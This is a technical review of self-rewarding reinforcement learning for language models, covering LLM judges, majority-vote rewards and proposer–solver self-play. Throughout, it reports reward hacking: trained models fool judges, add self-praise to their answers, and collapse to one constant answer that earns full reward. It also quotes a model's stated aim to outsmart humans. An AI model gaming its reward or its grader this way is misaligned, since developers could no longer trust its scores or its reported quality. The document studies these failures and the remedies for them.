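Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from another author. A judge's high approval rate for its own answers does not prove this bias, because the answers may be better or the judge may be lenient with everyone. To separate these explanations, at least two models must judge their own and each other's answers, and the comparison must hold quality constant. Jin and colleagues used this design in a study of medical images and found that judges were much more likely to accept their own errors than another model's.

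Zhou's results allow a rough comparison of this kind for school mathematics. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-4B | Wrong answers by Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 54% |

Most of the difference in the first row seems to come from Qwen's wrong answers being more convincing than Gemma's. Qwen's acceptance rate was 30 points higher for its own wrong answers than for Gemma's, but Gemma's was also 22 points higher for Qwen's. That leaves about 8 points for self-preference, a figure that combines both judges' biases. The estimate is rough because the two models wrote their answers under different length limits and the samples of questions differed.

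A model's general preference for its own text would do little harm in these training loops, since the same model writes every candidate answer. If the judge adds half a point to every answer, neither GRPO's advantages nor the order of DPO's pairs changes. The reported grades would be too high, but the weight updates would be the same. A bias distorts training when it favours some of the model's answers over others, for example those that repeat an error the judge would also make.

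### Frozen, separate and multiple judges

Freezing the judge keeps it from becoming more lenient as training changes the model's weights, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's existing mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, the original Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, accuracy also peaked and then declined under two frozen judges from other model families.

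Wrong answers that fool one judge often fool another, though different judges may have different weaknesses. Zhou gave the answers from the Qwen3-4B experiment to other models to grade. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after. The share rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B.

Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to all accept an answer reduced errors, but 55% of wrong answers still passed after training. When Zhou used this unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training also became easier to fool. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the answering model's own verdict with those of three frozen models, and accuracy still collapsed.

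Using several judges can reduce random mistakes, but training pushes the model toward answers that all of them accept. If the judges all respond to the same signs of a plausible solution, the model can still learn to produce those signs, even if more judges are added.

### Pairwise comparison and changing rubrics

A score out of ten is useful only if the judge applies the scale consistently, whereas a pairwise comparison just requires the judge to decide which of two answers is better. Motwani and colleagues use pairwise comparisons to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins, so five wins out of seven give 0.71.

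The average reward in each group is always 0.5, so it cannot rise as the author learns to write what the judge prefers, but it is also no use for measuring whether the stories are improving.

They also adapt the generation-verification gap to comparisons. Let $Q$ be a story's true quality and $q$ the probability that the judge picks the better of two stories. The expected gain from choosing between two stories is

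$$\text{gap} = \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\,|Q(y)-Q(y')|, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|Q(y)-Q(y')|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mu}.$$

If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, a small update of strength $\beta$ raises average quality by about $\beta/2$ times the gap. If training produces stories the judge wrongly prefers, $\nu$ becomes negative and quality falls.

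The other part of the method is a rubric, or list of criteria, that grows during training. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore add a criterion every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion receives half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

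Training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores produced some damaged text. One story introduced a journalist who had covered small-town oddities for "__+#" instead of a length of time. A measure of repeated phrases was 11.5 for the original model, 13.6 after training with the fixed rubric, and 7.5 after training with the full method.

Motwani and colleagues also tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and tried the method's two parts separately. The second column of the table gives the share of comparisons, judged by GPT-5.2, that the trained model won against the original.

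| Training method | Stories: win rate | Health: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparison | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain on stories, and the growing rubric for most of the gain on health questions. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists side effects, are easier to score consistently than the quality of a plot. The order of the criteria seems to matter little, since three random orders worked at least as well as the planned one.

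Three human annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred those from the full method 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence of real improvement, because the annotators' judgments were not used in training. However, they compared the trained model only with the original, so their preferences do not show whether the growing rubric is better than a fixed one. Claude 4.5 Opus, another judge not used in training, preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score, 40.0 instead of 40.8.

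### Adding a small share of external checks

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the late collapse by including the correct answer in the judging prompt for some of the problems. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting.

The form of the reward may also explain why so few examples were enough. Once the author can make the judge almost certain to say yes, $\log p$ is close to 0 for every solution, so the rewards within each group barely differ. For a problem with a known answer, the judge might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.001, which makes the reward about $-6.9$. The version of GRPO used here does not divide by the standard deviation, so a problem with such a large difference in rewards would affect the weights far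 more than the others. If that is the reason, ordinary GRPO, which does divide by it, might need a larger share of checked problems.

External checks can also cover only part of an answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict an environment's responses, and a judge scores the predictions. According to the paper, the model can raise its score by adding praise of its own prediction, so a rule-based program supplies part of the reward. Praise does not increase the reward where the program can determine the correct output.

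A small set of known answers is a less reliable test of a judge if developers have also used it to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. An automatic optimiser also exploited a judge without changing any weights, by rewriting another model's prompt so that every explanation began with stock vocabulary that the judge favoured.

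### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou found another remedy that needs no answer key, which is to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the author's. With this requirement, Qwen3-4B accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution before judging did not help much, and it still accepted 72%. The author's answer was visible in both cases, so the judge could apparently solve the problems but tended to accept an answer it had not yet tried to find itself.

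If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge and the author had the same weights, but the judge was far more accurate because the author had to answer without reasoning at length.

Zhou then used a version of this check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the author's answer. Over two rounds and three runs, the check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented reward hacking, but the author's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

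The method requires a capable judge and a final answer that a program can compare. On programming problems, it made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly less reliable, because most of that model's solutions were wrong. The method also makes the reward depend on whether two attempts by the same model agree. Majority-vote rewards rely on the same principle.

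## Training experiments that reward agreement among the model's own answers

When a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program can reward the most common answer. Training then needs questions, but no answer key, judging prompt or second role for the model.

### How a vote becomes a reward

Suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20% discount, and a model has to find the original price. In 16 rollouts, it answers £48 seven times, by adding 20% to £40. It gives the right answer, £50, five times, and four other answers once each. For a rollout $y_i$ with final answer $a(y_i)$, the majority-vote reward is

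$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[a(y_i) = \hat a], \qquad \hat a = \text{the most common of } a(y_1), \dots, a(y_{16}).$$

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which the table compares with those from an answer key.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| £48 | 7 | −0.67 | +1.13 |
| £50 | 5 | +1.48 | −0.88 |
| Others | 4 | −0.67 | −0.88 |

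Voting reverses the training signal for 12 of the 16 rollouts, but it still lowers the probability of the four answers outside the majority, as an answer key would.

This is a minimal case of a model supplying its own environment. The model has one prompt and writes no critique, grade or tool response. Each of the 16 answers is an action, and together they determine the reward for each one. A program only extracts the answers and counts them as votes. Training changes the policy and therefore the votes, so the same answer can earn a different reward later.

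The method relies on the model's most common answer being right more often than a single answer, which is a form of the generation-verification gap. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions, Qwen3-4B-Base was right 18.5% of the time with a single answer and 50.3% of the time with the most common of 64 answers.

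### Self-rewarded training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority voting, with 32 answers to each of 16 questions at every step. They compared this with training on an answer key, using three sets of mathematics problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past papers of the AIME competition, and 17,398 generally harder ones from the DAPO collection. They tested the models on recent competition papers.

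On MATH and AIME, voting did about as well as the answer key. On DAPO, accuracy with voting at first rose as fast as with the key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final accuracy with the key. It then fell, while the run with the key kept improving. Accuracy with voting also fell on MATH after more than two passes through the data. At its peak, voting had roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy on the test papers.

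The fall on DAPO coincided with jumps in the majority-vote reward and in the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its original version.

### One answer for every question

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with 1 and a few unrelated words. If all 32 rollouts answer 1, each earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy under this reward, just as always awarding the top grade was optimal in Africa and Ting's self-grading process.

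A model's accuracy can collapse without its reasoning breaking down first. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting. The model's accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it answered 0 to every question.

One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction $k\omega$. The model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$, then again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward. The model could still solve these problems, but training had changed its final answer, the only line that the program reads.

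Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early:** They held out 1% of DAPO with known answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- **Fixed labels:** They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them throughout training. This was more stable and reached similar accuracy. A model that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the original majority was 1.
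- **Easier questions:** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed most. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes, and it reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with the answer key.

Stopping early needs an external check, while the other two remedies need none.

Another stabiliser is to ask the question in different words. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe a method called Co-Reward, which holds a second vote among answers to a rephrased question. With $\hat a$ and $\hat a'$ for the two majority answers, the reward is

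$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[a(y) = \hat a] + \mathbf{1}[a(y) = \hat a'].$$

If the rephrased question states that £40 is 80% of the original price, fewer rollouts may answer £48, and the majority answers to the two versions may differ. Rephrasing can therefore reduce errors that depend on wording. It does not remove the incentive to collapse, because a model that answers 0 to every question still gives the same majority answer to both versions.

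### Convergence on the first majority

He and colleagues also prove a theorem about where majority voting leads. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a question, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

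For the coat, with $\beta = 1$, three such rounds would raise the probability of £48 from 44% to 68%, then 85%, then 94%. The probability of £50 would fall from 31% to about 3%. The theorem shows that $p$ approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes enough progress. This process is a special case of sharpening, with the model's most common answer in place of its most probable text.

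In practice, each update moves the model only partway to its target. To check the two assumptions, He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. In 50 steps, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5%, and the majority answer never changed.

The theorem's penalty applies to movement from the latest policy, so it limits the change in each round but not the total change. A penalty on movement from the original policy would limit the total, because the odds could grow by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in total. But with the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, that factor is $e^{1000}$, so the limit would have almost no effect.

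The theorem explains the early gains better than the collapse. If every question converged on its initial majority answer, final accuracy would equal the share of questions whose initial majority answer was correct. For the hard problems above, accuracy would rise from 18.5% to 50.3%. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would answer 0 to a question about sucrose unless 0 was the most common answer at the start.

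### Rise and fall under five rewards

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, which a program computes from the probabilities the model assigned while writing an answer. In the table, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over tokens at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it wrote, and $T$ is the length of the answer. $U$ is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $H$ is entropy.

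| Reward | Formula | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $\mathbf{1}[a(y) = \hat a]$ | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

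The two rewards fail differently because their formulas treat length differently. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token answer earns a probability reward of 0.37, but a 300-token answer earns only 0.05. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this advantage for short answers, but it lets the model raise its reward through repetition. If an answer has an average log-probability of −0.10 and the model doubles its length with repeated phrases that it is almost certain to write, the average rises to about −0.05.

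Early in training, rewards based on majority voting worked as well as or better than rewards based on the answer key on three competition tests. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied four settings, including the number of rollouts and the strength of the penalty, and performance eventually declined in nearly every run. With the most stable settings, training lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before this happened.

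They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

A further test showed that training on one problem can still help with another, though not how often this happens. The model trained separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But the model had also learned to solve those two when it trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answers.

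### Training on a few questions

Repeating a small set of questions was safer than training on a large one. He and colleagues trained with majority-vote rewards for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions, but runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When they tried three random selections of questions at each of two sizes, all three runs stayed stable with 32 questions and all three collapsed with 512.

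The model did not collapse even when trained on 32 questions chosen because its original majority answers were wrong. It came to give the same wrong answer to each question every time, but it improved on two separate competition tests.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this stability arises because a question provides no learning signal once all its rollouts agree. With 30 questions, the model soon reaches this point on all of them and training stops, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which its answers still differ. According to He and colleagues, the small sets also moved the model less far from its original version, with about half as much divergence for 32 questions as for 512.

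Developers can use voting among a model's own answers to adapt it to a particular test before it takes the test, without seeing the correct answers. In one run on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up, and it also rose on a different competition.

### Which models benefit

He and colleagues propose predicting how much a model would gain from training with an answer key by measuring how soon it collapses when trained on majority-vote rewards. They define the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of those rewards match the true rewards. For seven models from three families, it ranged from step 14 to step 195 under deliberately aggressive settings. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from the answer key. Measuring the collapse step took 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven models with the key took 6.66 billion.

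The measure requires an answer key because its definition compares each reward with the true one, although the paper describes it as needing no correct answers. A sudden jump in the majority-vote reward might serve as a substitute, but the paper does not test this.

Rahman and colleagues found that among the models they tested, majority voting brought lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining. Self-certainty ended in collapse in every setting. To test whether the extra pretraining explained the gains, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written reasoning. Majority voting then improved its accuracy substantially. It did not help when the same problems came with solutions but no reasoning traces. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of model families, because the starting model was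 the same.

### A contrasting run with self-verification

For comparison, He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the number puzzle that Bensal and colleagues used. The model wrote an equation, then judged under another prompt whether it was correct, and that judgment was the reward. They call this an external reward because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the equation, but the model is still grading itself.

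Using the model's own verdicts as the reward worked much better than using trajectory-level entropy. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy found ways to exploit them, but they then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them. Performance might still have declined in a longer run, as it did in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment after early success.

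### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues argue that the theorem should not treat each question separately, because training adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions and makes a single update to shared weights.

In batches of 64 to 128 questions, almost all of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions in the batch. The question's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% in a Llama model with batches of 64.

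A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one right answer. The update from majority voting still raised the expected true reward on 82% of these questions.

Whether the whole update is right then depends on how the errors add up. A hundred steps of equal length in the same direction cover a hundred times the distance of one step. In unrelated directions, they typically end only about ten step lengths from the start. For $B$ vectors with root-mean-square length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$,

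$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = B s^2 \big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

When the vectors have equal lengths, $\rho$ is their average cosine, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into one part along the true-label update and another at right angles to it. A change in the part along the true-label update only makes the step longer or shorter. The length of the part at right angles, divided by the length of the true-label update, is the misdirection $R$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions has a wrong majority, then

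$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are the length and alignment of the errors after removing any part along the true-label update, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the length and alignment of the true-label gradients. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, and $\rho_g = 0.02$.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unaligned | Misdirection if errors have alignment 0.04 |
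|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

With aligned errors, no batch size can bring the misdirection below a floor of

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.04/0.02} \approx 0.42,$$

which turns the update by about 23 degrees if its other part is unchanged. With unaligned errors, the misdirection vanishes as the batch grows. A higher error rate means only that a larger batch is necessary.

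### Measuring the gradients

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from voting had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as random rewards produce, so they behaved like the unaligned errors in the table.

Wilson and colleagues also compared the majority-vote and true-label updates on five models before any training. Two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and used this difference as a benchmark. Let $X$ be the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the true-label update on the other. Let $Y$ be the cosine between the two halves with true labels, and $Z$ the same with majority votes. The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates the cosine between the majority-vote and true-label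 updates for an unlimited number of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831} \approx 1.00$.

| Model | True labels on both halves | Votes on one half, true labels on the other | Corrected cosine, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
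| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Values above 1 reflect sampling error. As far as the data show, voting and true labels push all five models in the same direction on average. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because a cosine of 0.92 would allow a difference of 23 degrees.

The comparison also leaves out questions on which every rollout had the same true reward (92 of the 256 in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch). True labels give no gradient on these questions, but voting often does. Including them left the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Voting therefore adds considerable noise on questions the model never solves.

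### Random and rule-based errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels in two ways to separate the number of errors from their direction. They flipped the same share of rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-label update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
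|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping rewards with probability $\varepsilon$ changes the expected reward from $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the true one. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as long but points in the same direction. The length rule favours short answers on every question, so its errors add up. When it gets 30% of rewards wrong, the update points slightly away from the true one.

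Rewards for confidence also favour one kind of answer on every question. After a correction for length, the self-certainty update had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true-label update for the Qwen models, but 0.76 to 0.79 for the Llama models. This may help explain why training on self-certainty collapsed even where majority voting worked.

Longer training runs support the idea that the error rate alone does not determine whether training works. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and trained for 496 updates. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once half of the labels were wrong. The labels stayed fixed, so the model could not increase its reward by making its answers agree.

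### Whether the two accounts conflict

The theorem assumes that a question's majority answer never changes, and He and colleagues checked this by training on one question at a time. When questions are trained in a batch, updates from other questions can change the majority answer. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps with majority voting, it was correct on 13 of those 66, nearly three times the rate they would expect from resampling alone. It became wrong on 3 of the 68 problems where it had been correct.

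Shared weights can also change a majority for the worse, as when the science model came to answer 0 to everything. Once answering 0 earns reward on many questions, the errors on those questions all push the model towards the same output. In the formula, $\rho_e$ rises and a larger batch no longer removes the misdirection. The batch argument is therefore compatible with a collapse and suggests how one could happen. None of these studies measured the alignment of errors during a collapse, which would test this explanation.

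The two accounts also cover different lengths of training. Wilson and colleagues compared updates at the start and at steps 10 and 20 of a 26-step run, which covered less than a quarter of its questions. Their results at step 10 were too noisy to calculate a corrected cosine, but at step 20 the corrected cosine was again 1.00. The declines on DAPO began after hundreds of steps. Over nine early steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true-label gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The errors were nearly unrelated but built up slightly faster than chance would predict.

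Training on true labels also led to higher final accuracy. By step 20, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with training on majority votes and 26 points with training on true labels. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with training on majority votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training on majority votes mainly made the model give its majority answer more often, as the theorem predicts. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap, so the cause is probably something other than individual updates pointing in the wrong direction.

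Based on the batch argument, Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate, and they recommend fresh and varied questions. But the runs that repeated 32 questions were the stable ones, perhaps because training stops once the answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a steady supply of new questions drives a model towards giving the same answer to every question. The disagreement matters for systems that apply the same vote to questions the model writes itself, because these systems can keep producing new questions.

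## Training experiments in which the model sets its own tasks

Majority-vote training still needs someone to supply the questions, but a model can write those too. When it does, one prompt makes the model a proposer, which writes tasks, and another makes it a solver, which attempts them.

If the proposer were trained only on the solver's reward, it would learn to set tasks the solver already gets right. Designers therefore give the proposer its own reward, which usually rises as the solver succeeds less often.

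### The proposer and solver loop

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model in both roles on tasks made from short Python programs. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. There are three types of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Here [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
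- **Induction:** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also work on the other half.

Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input but no output. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
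2. Python runs the program twice. The task enters the training pool if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output both times.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. An update trains the shared weights on both roles.

The second step is a data gate, a filter that decides which self-written tasks training may use. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

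$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say this reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty, although it is highest when only one attempt succeeds. The two are consistent because the solver usually fails every attempt at a very hard task, which gives no reward. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this peaks at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. A task with a 1% chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.07.

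Absolute Zero training raised the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the training used only Python programs. The final average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of this size, which was trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But that earlier model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. From the same start, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower than that model, at 46.8.

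Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, but 4.5 when trained on curated mathematics problems instead.

Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver's tokens, the average for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model was 45.4 instead of 46.8. The proposer still changed in that run because it shared the solver's weights. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8.

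The only task people supplied was a program that returns its own input. However, Python ran every program to get its true output, and the solver's reward depended on that output. This corrected the model when it misunderstood a program it had written. These checks did not cover the model's reasoning. The Llama version once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

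### A challenger without an interpreter

An interpreter can't be used to check whether the answer to an everyday request is helpful. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead scored answers with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct played both a challenger, which wrote instructions, and a solver, which answered each one several times. The challenger's reward is $-V(q)$, where $V(q)$ is the average score of the answers to instruction $q$.

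Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, this one makes no exception for impossible tasks. The sample instructions became more extreme during training. After 1,000 rounds, the challenger generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

Some runs degenerated into nonsense, such as when the solver, trained with an earlier reward model from OpenAssistant, learned to answer most requests in Python even when this was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, giving points for a clear request and a useful reply. They add this score to both roles' rewards, so the challenger's reward becomes $-V(q) + V_Q(q)$, where $V_Q(q)$ is the average quality. A confusing instruction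 may still lower the solver's reward, but it also lowers the challenger's quality score.

GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Because ties counted separately, the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself. The self-play models won 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it, and the model trained with GRPO on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. When self-play continued from the GRPO model, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the quality score but fell to 40.0% without it. The largest gains were on open-ended conversation, and results on one set of typical chatbot requests got worse.

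"Data-free" here means only that nobody supplied the training instructions. The reward model had been trained on preference data collected elsewhere, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of its scores limits how good the solver can become.

### Separating the data gate from the reward

Absolute Zero has both a data gate and an exact reward, so its results do not show which of them keeps training stable. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, using one prompt template for the proposer and another for the solver, which predicts the outputs of Python programs. They changed three parts of the loop:

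- **The gate:** When on, it admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When off, it admits every response in a readable format.
- **The solver's reward:** This is either 1 for matching Python's output, or the share of 16 answers that agree. If ten answers agree, each of the ten earns 0.625.
- **The proposer's reward:** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. Success means matching either Python's output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.

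The experiment was repeated on a controlled version of the coding task, which used a small invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, and the model had not seen the language in pretraining.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Accuracy on coding | Accuracy on the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
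| True outputs | True outputs | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | | | About 0.14 | About 0.53 |

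On coding, every run with the gate improved greatly, while every run without it fell almost to zero. The run with claimed outputs, agreement and a gate used no true outputs in either reward, so Python served mainly to reject programs that failed or gave varying results. Surprisingly, its accuracy still came within 0.04 of the run that used true outputs in both rewards. However, these runs lasted at most 700 steps, and majority-vote training on fixed questions has sometimes collapsed only after several hundred steps.

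Without the gate, training on coding failed in two ways. When the reward was based on agreement, the solver's answers converged whether or not they were right, and the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy approached 1 within about 200 steps. When the reward was based on true outputs, the proposer wrote programs whose results depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. The solver could not predict these results, so its reward provided no useful training signal.

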